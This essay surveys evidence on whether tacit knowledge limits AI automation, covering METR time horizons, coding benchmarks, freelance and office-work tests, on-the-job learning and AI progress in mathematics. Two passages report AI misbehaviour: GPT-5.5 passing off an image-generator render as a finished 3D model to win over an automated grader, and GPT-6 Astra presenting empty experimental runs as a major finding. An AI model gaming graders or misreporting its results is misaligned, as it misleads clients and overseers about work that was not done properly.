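METR is better known for its time horizons, which measure what AI can do by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes an average of the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time the task takes people.

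The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h. When t equals h, the chance is one half. In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. That fits a β of about 1.

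*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It reports that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. If β is still about 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes 90% of tasks that take people three hours and 80% of those that take just under seven.

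Estimates of individual models' time horizons are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's older task set contained few long tasks, and METR had contractors' completion times for even fewer. The new tasks help with this shortage. In March 2026, METR (2026) also corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Neither problem is nearly large enough to undo the rise in horizons from one hour to more than a day.

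METR's tasks leave out background knowledge, which matters for the argument about tacit knowledge. METR designs them so that a person can start without any, and it advises people to read a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. It notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with the code.

Real work is also messier than METR's original tasks. METR scored those tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or having to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had about 3 of them and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have at least 9. Each extra kind lowered the agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points. But between 2023 and 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 points in both the messier half and the cleaner half. If messy tasks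 required a skill that machines cannot learn, success on the messier half should have levelled off.

Some tasks in the November update had no automatic check. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Horizons inside AI companies

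Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published figures on its researchers' use of agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They monitored training runs well but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference software, which runs a finished model.

A model with a 27-hour horizon should do far better than 46% on tasks of two to four hours. Part of the discrepancy may arise because METR counts a newcomer's hours, while OpenAI may count those of researchers who know the code. If so, METR's finding that newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long would turn two to four hours into 10 to 72, a range that includes 27. That finding comes from only five issues, so it shows at most that the two sets of figures need not conflict.

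Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much wider gap at higher reliability. Extrapolations of METR's chart imply that by September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. Naam says this is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data, which would make OpenAI's figure about 12 minutes. Local knowledge alone can't explain a gap that large.

But the comparison exaggerates the gap. The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting scores on a separate index of benchmarks, not from a METR measurement. Critics have also objected to Naam that some real requests are impossible to fulfil as stated. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β at 1, the longest tasks it can do at 80% overall then shrink from a quarter of its horizon to a sixteenth. Even so, agents inside OpenAI are evidently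 much less reliable than the benchmark results suggest, and reliability matters most when an agent is left unsupervised.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Coding benchmarks mostly grade a change by running tests. A maintainer reviewing the same change also asks whether it is readable, whether it fits the project's conventions and whether it will cause trouble later.

In March, METR (2026) compared maintainers' decisions with test results. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that AI had written for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from real issues. The share they accepted was much smaller than the share that passed the tests, by an average of 24 percentage points according to daily.dev, which says that maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Because maintainers are inconsistent, METR also had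 them review changes by human programmers and adjusted for how many of those they rejected. After this adjustment, the AI still scored only about half as high as it did on the benchmark.

Taste was only one reason for the refusals. Some changes broke other parts of the software, and others didn't do what the issue asked for. More thorough tests could have caught both problems without anyone's tacit knowledge.

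Cognition built the FrontierCode benchmark around a maintainer's decision whether to accept a code change. Maintainers of open-source projects supply real issues and write a rubric for each one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines tests the agent never sees with this rubric, which covers whether the change works, breaks anything else, is cleanly written and follows the project's conventions. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. In a comparison that Anthropic published in November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%.

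Cognition picks hard issues, so a score of 49.1% doesn't mean maintainers would refuse half of the ordinary changes AI makes. The rubric contains only what the maintainers thought to write down, so a change could satisfy every criterion and still strike the maintainer as wrong. But developers can also use a rubric that is good enough for grading to train models directly on the part of maintainers' judgment that they can state.

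### From more code to more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They compared the change in each developer's output after adopting an AI tool with the change among similar developers over the same period. Autocomplete, which finishes the line a programmer is typing, raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

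The gain was smaller for finished software than for code. Developers using all three kinds of tool made 180% more commits but worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. For interactive tools, Quartz reports 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases.

These results do not come from a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look better than it is. But the effect on releases could still grow, because code written today may not reach users for months and autonomous agents were new when the data ended. The data also cover only public projects, not companies' private software.

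Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the weak-link hypothesis, which says that the slowest stages of a process limit the gain from speeding up the others. If a stage takes a share s of the total time and becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including 30 hours of writing code. If AI triples the speed of writing code, those 30 hours become 10 and the project takes 80. The team can then complete 25% more projects in the same time (100/80 = 1.25). If AI wrote the code instantly, the gain would be only 43%, because the other 70 hours of work would remain.

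Here the stages follow one another and nobody can swap one for another. Demirer and colleagues allow some swapping and estimate how much. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to people, firms raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about a quarter of a percent. With that elasticity and equal weights on AI effort A and human effort H, the standard formula for output is

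Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, tripling the AI input while human effort stays the same raises output by 24%, and no amount of additional AI can raise it by more than 26%. In the 2003 model by Autor and colleagues, where the elasticity between routine and nonroutine work is 1, tripling one of two equally weighted inputs raises output by 73%. An elasticity as low as 0.25 therefore makes human effort a much tighter limit on output than economists assumed for earlier computers.

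The estimate is based on how people worked with these tools when they were new. A fixed elasticity also holds only if people keep doing the same part of the job, but each new tool so far has taken over more of the job.

Limits on automation seem weaker in the AI companies' own research. Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the increase from growing. Outsiders cannot check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR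 had found most informative.

If METR is right, a doubling is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 26%. The most likely reason for the difference is that AI companies have already reorganised their research around agents, while most developers on GitHub have only added a tool to their existing way of working. Even at AI companies, people still do some stages of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that people still chose the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

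### Whether review is the next stage to go

Someone has to read all this new code before it reaches users, so review is an obvious bottleneck. If review and testing take up another 30 hours of the 100-hour project above, and AI triples the speed of that work too, the project falls to 60 hours and the team completes 67% more projects instead of 25% more.

Much of code review is well suited to automation. Tests can check whether a change works, and other programs can check whether it follows a project's written rules. Some of Yahoo's skills include scripts that confirm a change meets company standards without a person's approval. A model can learn the unwritten rules from public projects, which have kept years of proposed changes along with reviewers' comments and their decisions to accept or refuse each change, much as other models learned from radiologists' stored reports.

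The reviewer's knowledge of why the software is as it is will be harder to replace, because much of it was never recorded. According to Shaw, a tool called Unblocked tries to reconstruct such reasons from a team's notes and conversations, but it needs access to all the team's internal discussions, and it cannot find a reason that nobody wrote or said. Companies can also lose this knowledge permanently. Shaw reports that Ford is trying to rehire senior engineers after losing critical expertise in attempts to replace people with AI.

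Working with AI agents may improve the record of why software was built the way it was. Programmers who write code by hand can keep their reasons to themselves, but when they delegate the work, they have to tell the agent what to build and often why. The company can store those instructions for later agents to look up. This would do little for decisions made years ago, so old, poorly documented systems will probably depend on people's memories for longer than new ones will.

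Legal responsibility could keep a person in the review process, as it does in radiology, even after AI has learned to review code well. But one engineer can approve the work of many agents.

Even with faster review, people's limited time would constrain app use. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

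## Freelance projects and office work

According to NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies".

By the end of 2025, agents had changed the way many programmers worked, but hardly any other office work. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport mentions an OpenAI agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. Altman had written that agents "may" join the workforce. He was writing about companies in general, and outside software this did not happen in 2025, although the word "may" makes his forecast hard to call false.

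Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, went further in February 2026. He expected AI to fully automate most of the tasks of workers such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people "within the next 12 to 18 months", as The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* reports. That period ends between February and August 2027, so it is too early to tell whether he was right.

Ten months in, it looks likely to fail. The best agents still cannot complete most paid freelance projects to a professional standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from her own workplace in November, and none met the standard for an employee. But scores are rising fast enough that the remaining months could change the outcome. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks Anthropic's newest model is "almost" as good as most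 human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an AI agent can do a whole freelance project well enough for a client to accept it. Its 240 projects include product designs, architectural plans, animations and data analyses. The researchers bought most of them as samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

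Each project consists of a written brief, the files the freelancer worked from, and the freelancer's finished work. An agent receives the brief and the files. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The researchers first tried written rubrics, but an agent could satisfy a rubric and still turn in work below professional standards, particularly in design. So they asked graders for an overall judgment, which makes the score depend partly on the graders' tacit knowledge.

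The graders agreed with each other 94% of the time, but high agreement was almost inevitable because they rejected nearly everything. Two graders who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² = 0.94). The researchers expect agreement to fall as AI's work gets better.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects. Graders marked 46% of the agents' submissions as poor quality, 36% as incomplete and 18% as having corrupted or unusable files (some had several faults). One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Another drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Avoiding these mistakes doesn't require deep tacit skill. The agents mostly failed to check their work, or could not see what was wrong with it. The submissions marked as poor quality are closer to failures of what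 people call taste or craft.

The best score then rose to 4.2% in early 2026 and 15.8% in mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the new model, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, released two months earlier. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about 6 points either way, so chance can't explain the rise.

Better working conditions account for some of the increase. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the mid-2026 tests, in which each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work until it approved the result or the money ran out. But models' results still varied widely under those conditions, from 6.3% for GPT-5.5 to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, told Newport that the technology behind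 agents would never deliver what the companies had promised. That claim is hard to defend now that agents complete two in five of these projects.

Longer projects were no harder for the agents than shorter ones, whereas in METR's time-horizon tests on software, longer tasks were harder. The agents could finish some digital art that would take a person hours in minutes, but they could not transcribe music or test a video game by playing it, both of which a skilled person can do quickly.

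If agents can do this work, clients should eventually hire fewer freelancers. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million Upwork contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings also became less predictive of who got hired, while their hourly rates became more predictive. That is roughly what would happen if clients thought AI could supply ordinary skill and saw less reason to pay for a proven freelancer. The data stop when the best agents could complete only about 4% of projects, so they are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

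AI has also created freelance work. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) summarises a study by OpenAI and Upwork, in which AI-related projects had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other projects of the same type. Advertised hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, and hourly contracts involved 41% more hours, so clients on AI-related projects were mostly buying more of people's time.

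### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers more conventional office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their real work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. A typical task requires a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and takes a professional about seven hours.

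The main results use 220 of the tasks. Experts in the same occupation compare unlabeled work from a professional and a model and say which is better. In autumn 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

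A score of 84.9% does not mean that an office could do without 85% of its staff. Two experts comparing the same pieces of work agreed only 71% of the time, so some of the wins are a matter of taste. The score also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. When experts looked again at the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis.

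Someone therefore has to check the work, and checking is slow. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) · H

where M is the model's time, R is the review time, w is the chance that the model's work is good enough, and H is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 5 minutes, and with w at 0.39 the expected time was about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

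If w rises to 0.849 and nothing else changes, the time falls to 175 minutes, which makes the expert 2.3 times as fast. Review time limits the speedup here, as it does in software. Even a model that always succeeded would make the expert only 3.5 times as fast if each review still took 109 minutes.

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 6.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. The gap probably comes from differences in what the worker has to make. Most GDPval tasks call for the kinds of documents that are very common in language models' training data, while many freelance projects require an agent to operate design software and judge the results by eye or ear. Hidden local knowledge can't explain a gap that large, because both tests provide a written brief and files.

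### Requirements missing from the brief

In an office, finding out what a client or manager wants can be much of the work. Both tests measure what AI can do after somebody has done that part and made the local knowledge explicit. The freelancers who completed the Remote Labor Index projects also supplied the briefs, and the researchers asked them for anything missing. The researchers left out projects that required talking to the client or working in a team. GDPval excluded tasks that involve "extensive tacit knowledge", and experts judged 89% of its tasks to be well specified.

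Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of that help by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, and had particular trouble working out the missing context.

The testing company Artificial Analysis built a larger test of this kind in June 2026. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks from four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. An agent might have to prepare a board presentation with some of the requirements in the instructions and others scattered through old emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts that sometimes contradict each other. The projects include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages.

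The best model at launch, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. This score understates its ability, because missing one criterion fails the whole task. If a task had ten independent criteria and a model met each one 70% of the time, it would meet all ten on about 3% of tasks (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). On a revised version of the test in November, Claude Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the criteria.

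Scattered information explained only some of the models' failures. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that depended only on the instructions and about 40% of those that required five or more files. Searching for unstated requirements therefore lowered their score by about 15 percentage points, but they failed about 45% of the criteria even when the instructions contained everything they needed. The hidden requirements were also all somewhere in the files. In a real job, a manager may never have written a requirement down, and an employee can then learn it only by asking.

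The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to its staff, but a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. AI did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

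GPT-6 Astra made a more worrying mistake. It ran a small experiment on other models but gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these empty results as a major finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first, a habit people usually learn from their own mistakes.

Epoch's test makes AI look slightly worse than it is, because the researchers removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove each task that AI masters, the test will always consist of tasks that AI can't do.

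### Learning on the job

Employees also start out without local knowledge. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are useful at work mainly because they can acquire it. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and picking out clips. The models' first attempts were passable, but later ones were no better. A human assistant might start at the same level and become valuable over several months by absorbing context, noticing mistakes and responding to corrections.

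Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils. Each one plays until the first mistake and then has to leave, and the teacher writes notes on the mistake for the next pupil. No pupil will learn to play well, however good the notes are.

Suppose an office has 20 unwritten rules, and each one matters in a tenth of its tasks, so the average task involves two of them. A new employee who breaks each rule once and remembers the correction makes 20 mistakes. A model that retains no corrections between tasks makes an average of two mistakes per task, or 1,000 over 500 tasks. Even if the model is much cleverer than the employee, correcting its mistakes could take more work than it saves.

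Patel gave roughly even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as people do, though he has since shortened his timelines. Developers have three ways to work on the problem of learning on the job.

The simplest approach is a longer context, which lets a model process more text at once. A million tokens is about 750,000 words. If an employee reads and hears 15,000 words in a working day, that is 50 days of experience. The model could read all of it before every task. In the AA-Briefcase results, models met fewer criteria when the evidence was spread over more files, which suggests that they use such material imperfectly. Text also leaves out much of what an employee learns, such as the look on a client's face.

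Written memory takes fewer resources. An agent saves notes about what it has learned and reads the relevant ones before the next task. In the example above, this brings the 1,000 mistakes back down to 20, if each rule fits in a note and the agent finds the right note in time. Yahoo's engineers did something similar when they wrote down the company's rules for coding agents.

Models have become better at using their own notes. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that saved notes improved the model's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as they had improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the best models were winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting, after struggling to win six months earlier. Games are a favourable case because their rules don't change and the player always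 learns the result.

The office tests have hardly measured memory. Agents in AA-Briefcase do each task separately and cannot carry over anything they did earlier in the project. An agent with good notes on that earlier work might do noticeably better.

Notes are good for storing facts and rules, but Patel's saxophone pupils lacked a skill. To teach a model a skill, a developer can keep training it on what happens at work. One common method leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones for each customer. Where the model has a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers (about 16.8 million), the method adds the product of two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original table.

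The main difficulty is getting enough feedback. Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, reported in September 2025 that it was retraining its autocomplete model several times a day, using data on which suggestions users accepted. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. But the tool handled more than 400 million requests a day. An office that reviews ten reports a week produces about 500 judgments a year, most of them on different kinds of report. Further training can also damage skills the model already had, and a company would not want its clients' secrets to end up in a model that its competitors use.

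People learn from far fewer corrections than this, so Patel identified a real weakness. But it is an engineering problem with several partial solutions, and each has improved since he wrote. If one of them works well, AI will also have an advantage no employee has, because every copy of a model can receive what one copy has learned.

### How AI companies collect office know-how

AI companies also try to teach models office work before the models are used in any particular office, mostly by paying people who already do that work. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers at $150 an hour to write instructions and build financial models. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI developers, turned the everyday work of bankers, consultants, lawyers and doctors into a benchmark, *The AI Productivity Index* (2025). The trade in such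 data has become quite specialised. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 14 data suppliers for a benchmark of only 206 tasks.

Finished work can be cheap to buy. Freelancers sold samples to the Remote Labor Index for an average of $41, while the projects in the final benchmark had cost an average of $633 to make. In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from past and present jobs after removing anything confidential.

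A model can learn what good work looks like from a finished report, but training by trial and error also requires a score for each attempt, so experts write a rubric and weight each criterion. A rubric for a financial memo might give 5 points for the right valuation, 3 for using the client's own figures and 2 for fitting on one page. A memo that meets the first and last criteria scores 7 out of 10. The model writes several memos, another model grades them, and training makes the memos that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

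This can teach a model what the experts put into the rubric, along with some skill they didn't describe but that the model needed to score well. But the model may also learn to satisfy the grader without doing the work well. The Center for AI Safety built an automated grader for the Remote Labor Index, and it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, although its 3D model was crude and untextured. A grader that doesn't open the 3D file will miss this and reward the submission.

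Simulated workplaces avoid some of this by checking what the agent did. In Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, each task creates a small imaginary company with customer records, an inbox and spreadsheets. The agent gets a request that a real employee might get, and a program then checks the company's data, not the agent's account of its work. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes 657 such tasks, in which agents also have to obey the company's rules. In the comparison Anthropic published in November, the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 53.9%.

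Developers can reset a simulated company and run it thousands of times, which makes it well suited to training. But the simulation contains only the customers, rules and accidents that its designers thought of. For example, it will not include a client who says yes in a meeting but means no unless someone who has met such clients adds one.

Recordings of people at work can show how a job is done without anyone having to describe it. Reuters reported in April 2026 that Meta planned to record its American employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI. A recording shows the order of someone's steps, which files they check twice and what they do when a program malfunctions. They would forget to mention much of this in an interview.

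A recording of someone using a computer does not show why they took each step. Xinyuan Wang and colleagues collected about 22,600 such recordings for a 2025 project called OpenCUA. Training on the screens and clicks alone worked poorly, so they had a language model write a plausible reason for each step and trained on those as well. That helped considerably, but the reasons were guesses. For an ordinary spreadsheet, a guess will usually be right. But if an accountant skips a step because of something a client said over lunch, the recording contains nothing that would let a model guess the reason.

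These methods therefore capture what bankers or accountants have in common much better than what one of them knows about a particular firm. A company can record its own staff to fill that gap, but the staff may not cooperate. As Silicon Continent points out, people in organisations keep some knowledge to themselves because sharing it would give away their bargaining power. Employees who expect the recordings to train their replacement have even more reason to withhold what they know.

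## Mathematics and judgments of quality

Mathematicians write down their results more completely than almost anyone else, but they have long said that they find those results by an intuition they can't put into words. A student can follow every step of a published proof and still have no idea how anyone thought of it. Some mathematicians say they also judge results by this kind of intuition. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) opens with Henri Poincaré's 1910 remark that mathematical beauty is "felt rather than formulated".

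AI researchers expected AI to take decades to solve the hardest problems in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences answered a survey that had already run three times since 2016 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). Their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize standing was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. A separate expert panel was more optimistic but gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

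In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, 28 years earlier than the survey's median forecast.

### From school contests to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2023 no AI system could earn a single point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, according to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025). A year later Google DeepMind's systems came one point short of a gold medal, and in 2025 several systems reached gold.

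AI's progress on research problems was modest at first. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by late May 2025 a team had tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. One of the mathematicians thought an expert might have got any one of those results in a few months.

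A year later AI disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. One mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation".

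Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. Experts had given even odds that scores would reach 75% by 2030, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) concludes that AI can now solve a well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. That figure seems too high for problems that nobody has solved before. The same paper reports that AI had solved 10 of FrontierMath's 49 open problems by the autumn, five of them without human help. The ten were made up of 6 of the 22 problems in the least important category and 4 of the other 27.

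Also in September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Millennium Prize problem is to determine whether their solutions always stay smooth. OpenAI's model constructed a case in which they do not, and checking the argument by computer took another 17 hours. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that the construction covers the versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid. Most people who refer to the problem mean the versions without such a force, and OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. The origin of the ideas is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of progress that he and his colleagues had made, while OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts he typed into its coding tool.

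On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The three withdrawn preprints had a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That rate is low, but a person who solved even a few long-standing problems would have had a distinguished career.

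The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. It holds that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Claude tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, but raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

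The proof came out on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

Christian Szegedy's 2024 target of a superhuman AI mathematician by 2026 was therefore much closer to the truth than the survey's median. AI is now better than nearly all mathematicians at solving problems that someone has already stated precisely. But Alpöge chose the problem and guided the work, and most of FrontierMath's open problems are still open, so it would be too strong to say that the target was fully met.

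### Why mathematical intuition gave way

A proof is hard to find but easy to check if it is written out in enough detail. Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and every step of their proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. This check requires no intuition and gives the same result every time.

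Suppose a proof takes ten decisions, and at each one there are 50 reasonable things to try, of which only one works. Someone choosing at random would succeed about once in 50¹⁰ attempts, or roughly once in 100 million billion. Intuition here means putting more probability on the right choice, even without being able to say why:

| Chance of the right choice at each decision | Attempts needed, on average |
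|---|---|
| 2% (random) | about 10¹⁷ |
| 10% | 10 billion |
| 50% | about 1,000 |
| 80% | about 9 |

If a proof takes ten decisions and a model gets each one right half the time, it will find a correct proof after about a thousand attempts. A proof checker identifies the correct one, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices in it. The model then does better on similar problems, so developers can give it harder ones. Nobody has to describe good intuition or even recognise it. Feigenbaum's knowledge engineers had to ask experts for their rules, but here developers only have to specify what counts as a proof.

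The same check helps after training. In May 2026 George Tsoukalas and colleagues described an agent that proposes ways to prove a statement and uses Lean to test the steps. It solved nine open problems posed by Erdős, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). A model that is often wrong can still be useful in such a system, because its mistakes waste only computing time.

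Lean can't be the whole explanation. *The Shape of Math To Come* points out that about half of the systems that reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 Olympiad worked entirely in ordinary language, with no formal checking. Models are also trained on a huge number of published proofs, and developers can check many answers without Lean, for example by comparing a final number with the known one. Success probably depends on having some easy and reliable way to tell right from wrong, and mathematics has several.

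It is also possible that AI got there mainly by trying far more ideas than a person could. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* treats a proof as a sequence of hints that would lead a good mathematician to it, and asks whether AI searches for such hints much less efficiently than people do. If it does, long proofs would soon take too much computation to find. In the example above, going from ten decisions to twenty at a 50% success rate raises the number of attempts from about a thousand to about a million. But long sequences of hints are very hard for people to find too, and the writer bet in May that progress was not about to level off, six months before the Riemann hypothesis was settled.

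The argument about automation depends little on whether Claude has something like a mathematician's intuition or a substitute for it. Harry Collins's robot could ride a bicycle by following a formula that no human rider could use. In mathematics, too, automating a skill did not require its best practitioners to explain it, which they could not do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experts disagree about whether the same will happen in other fields, because most of the evidence on training models to reason comes from mathematics and programming.

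### What a proof checker cannot judge

Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read 1,000 lines a day would need more than 46 years to get through it. Volunteers certified it in one day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities explain how in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

1. Experts in number theory had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
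2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same result.
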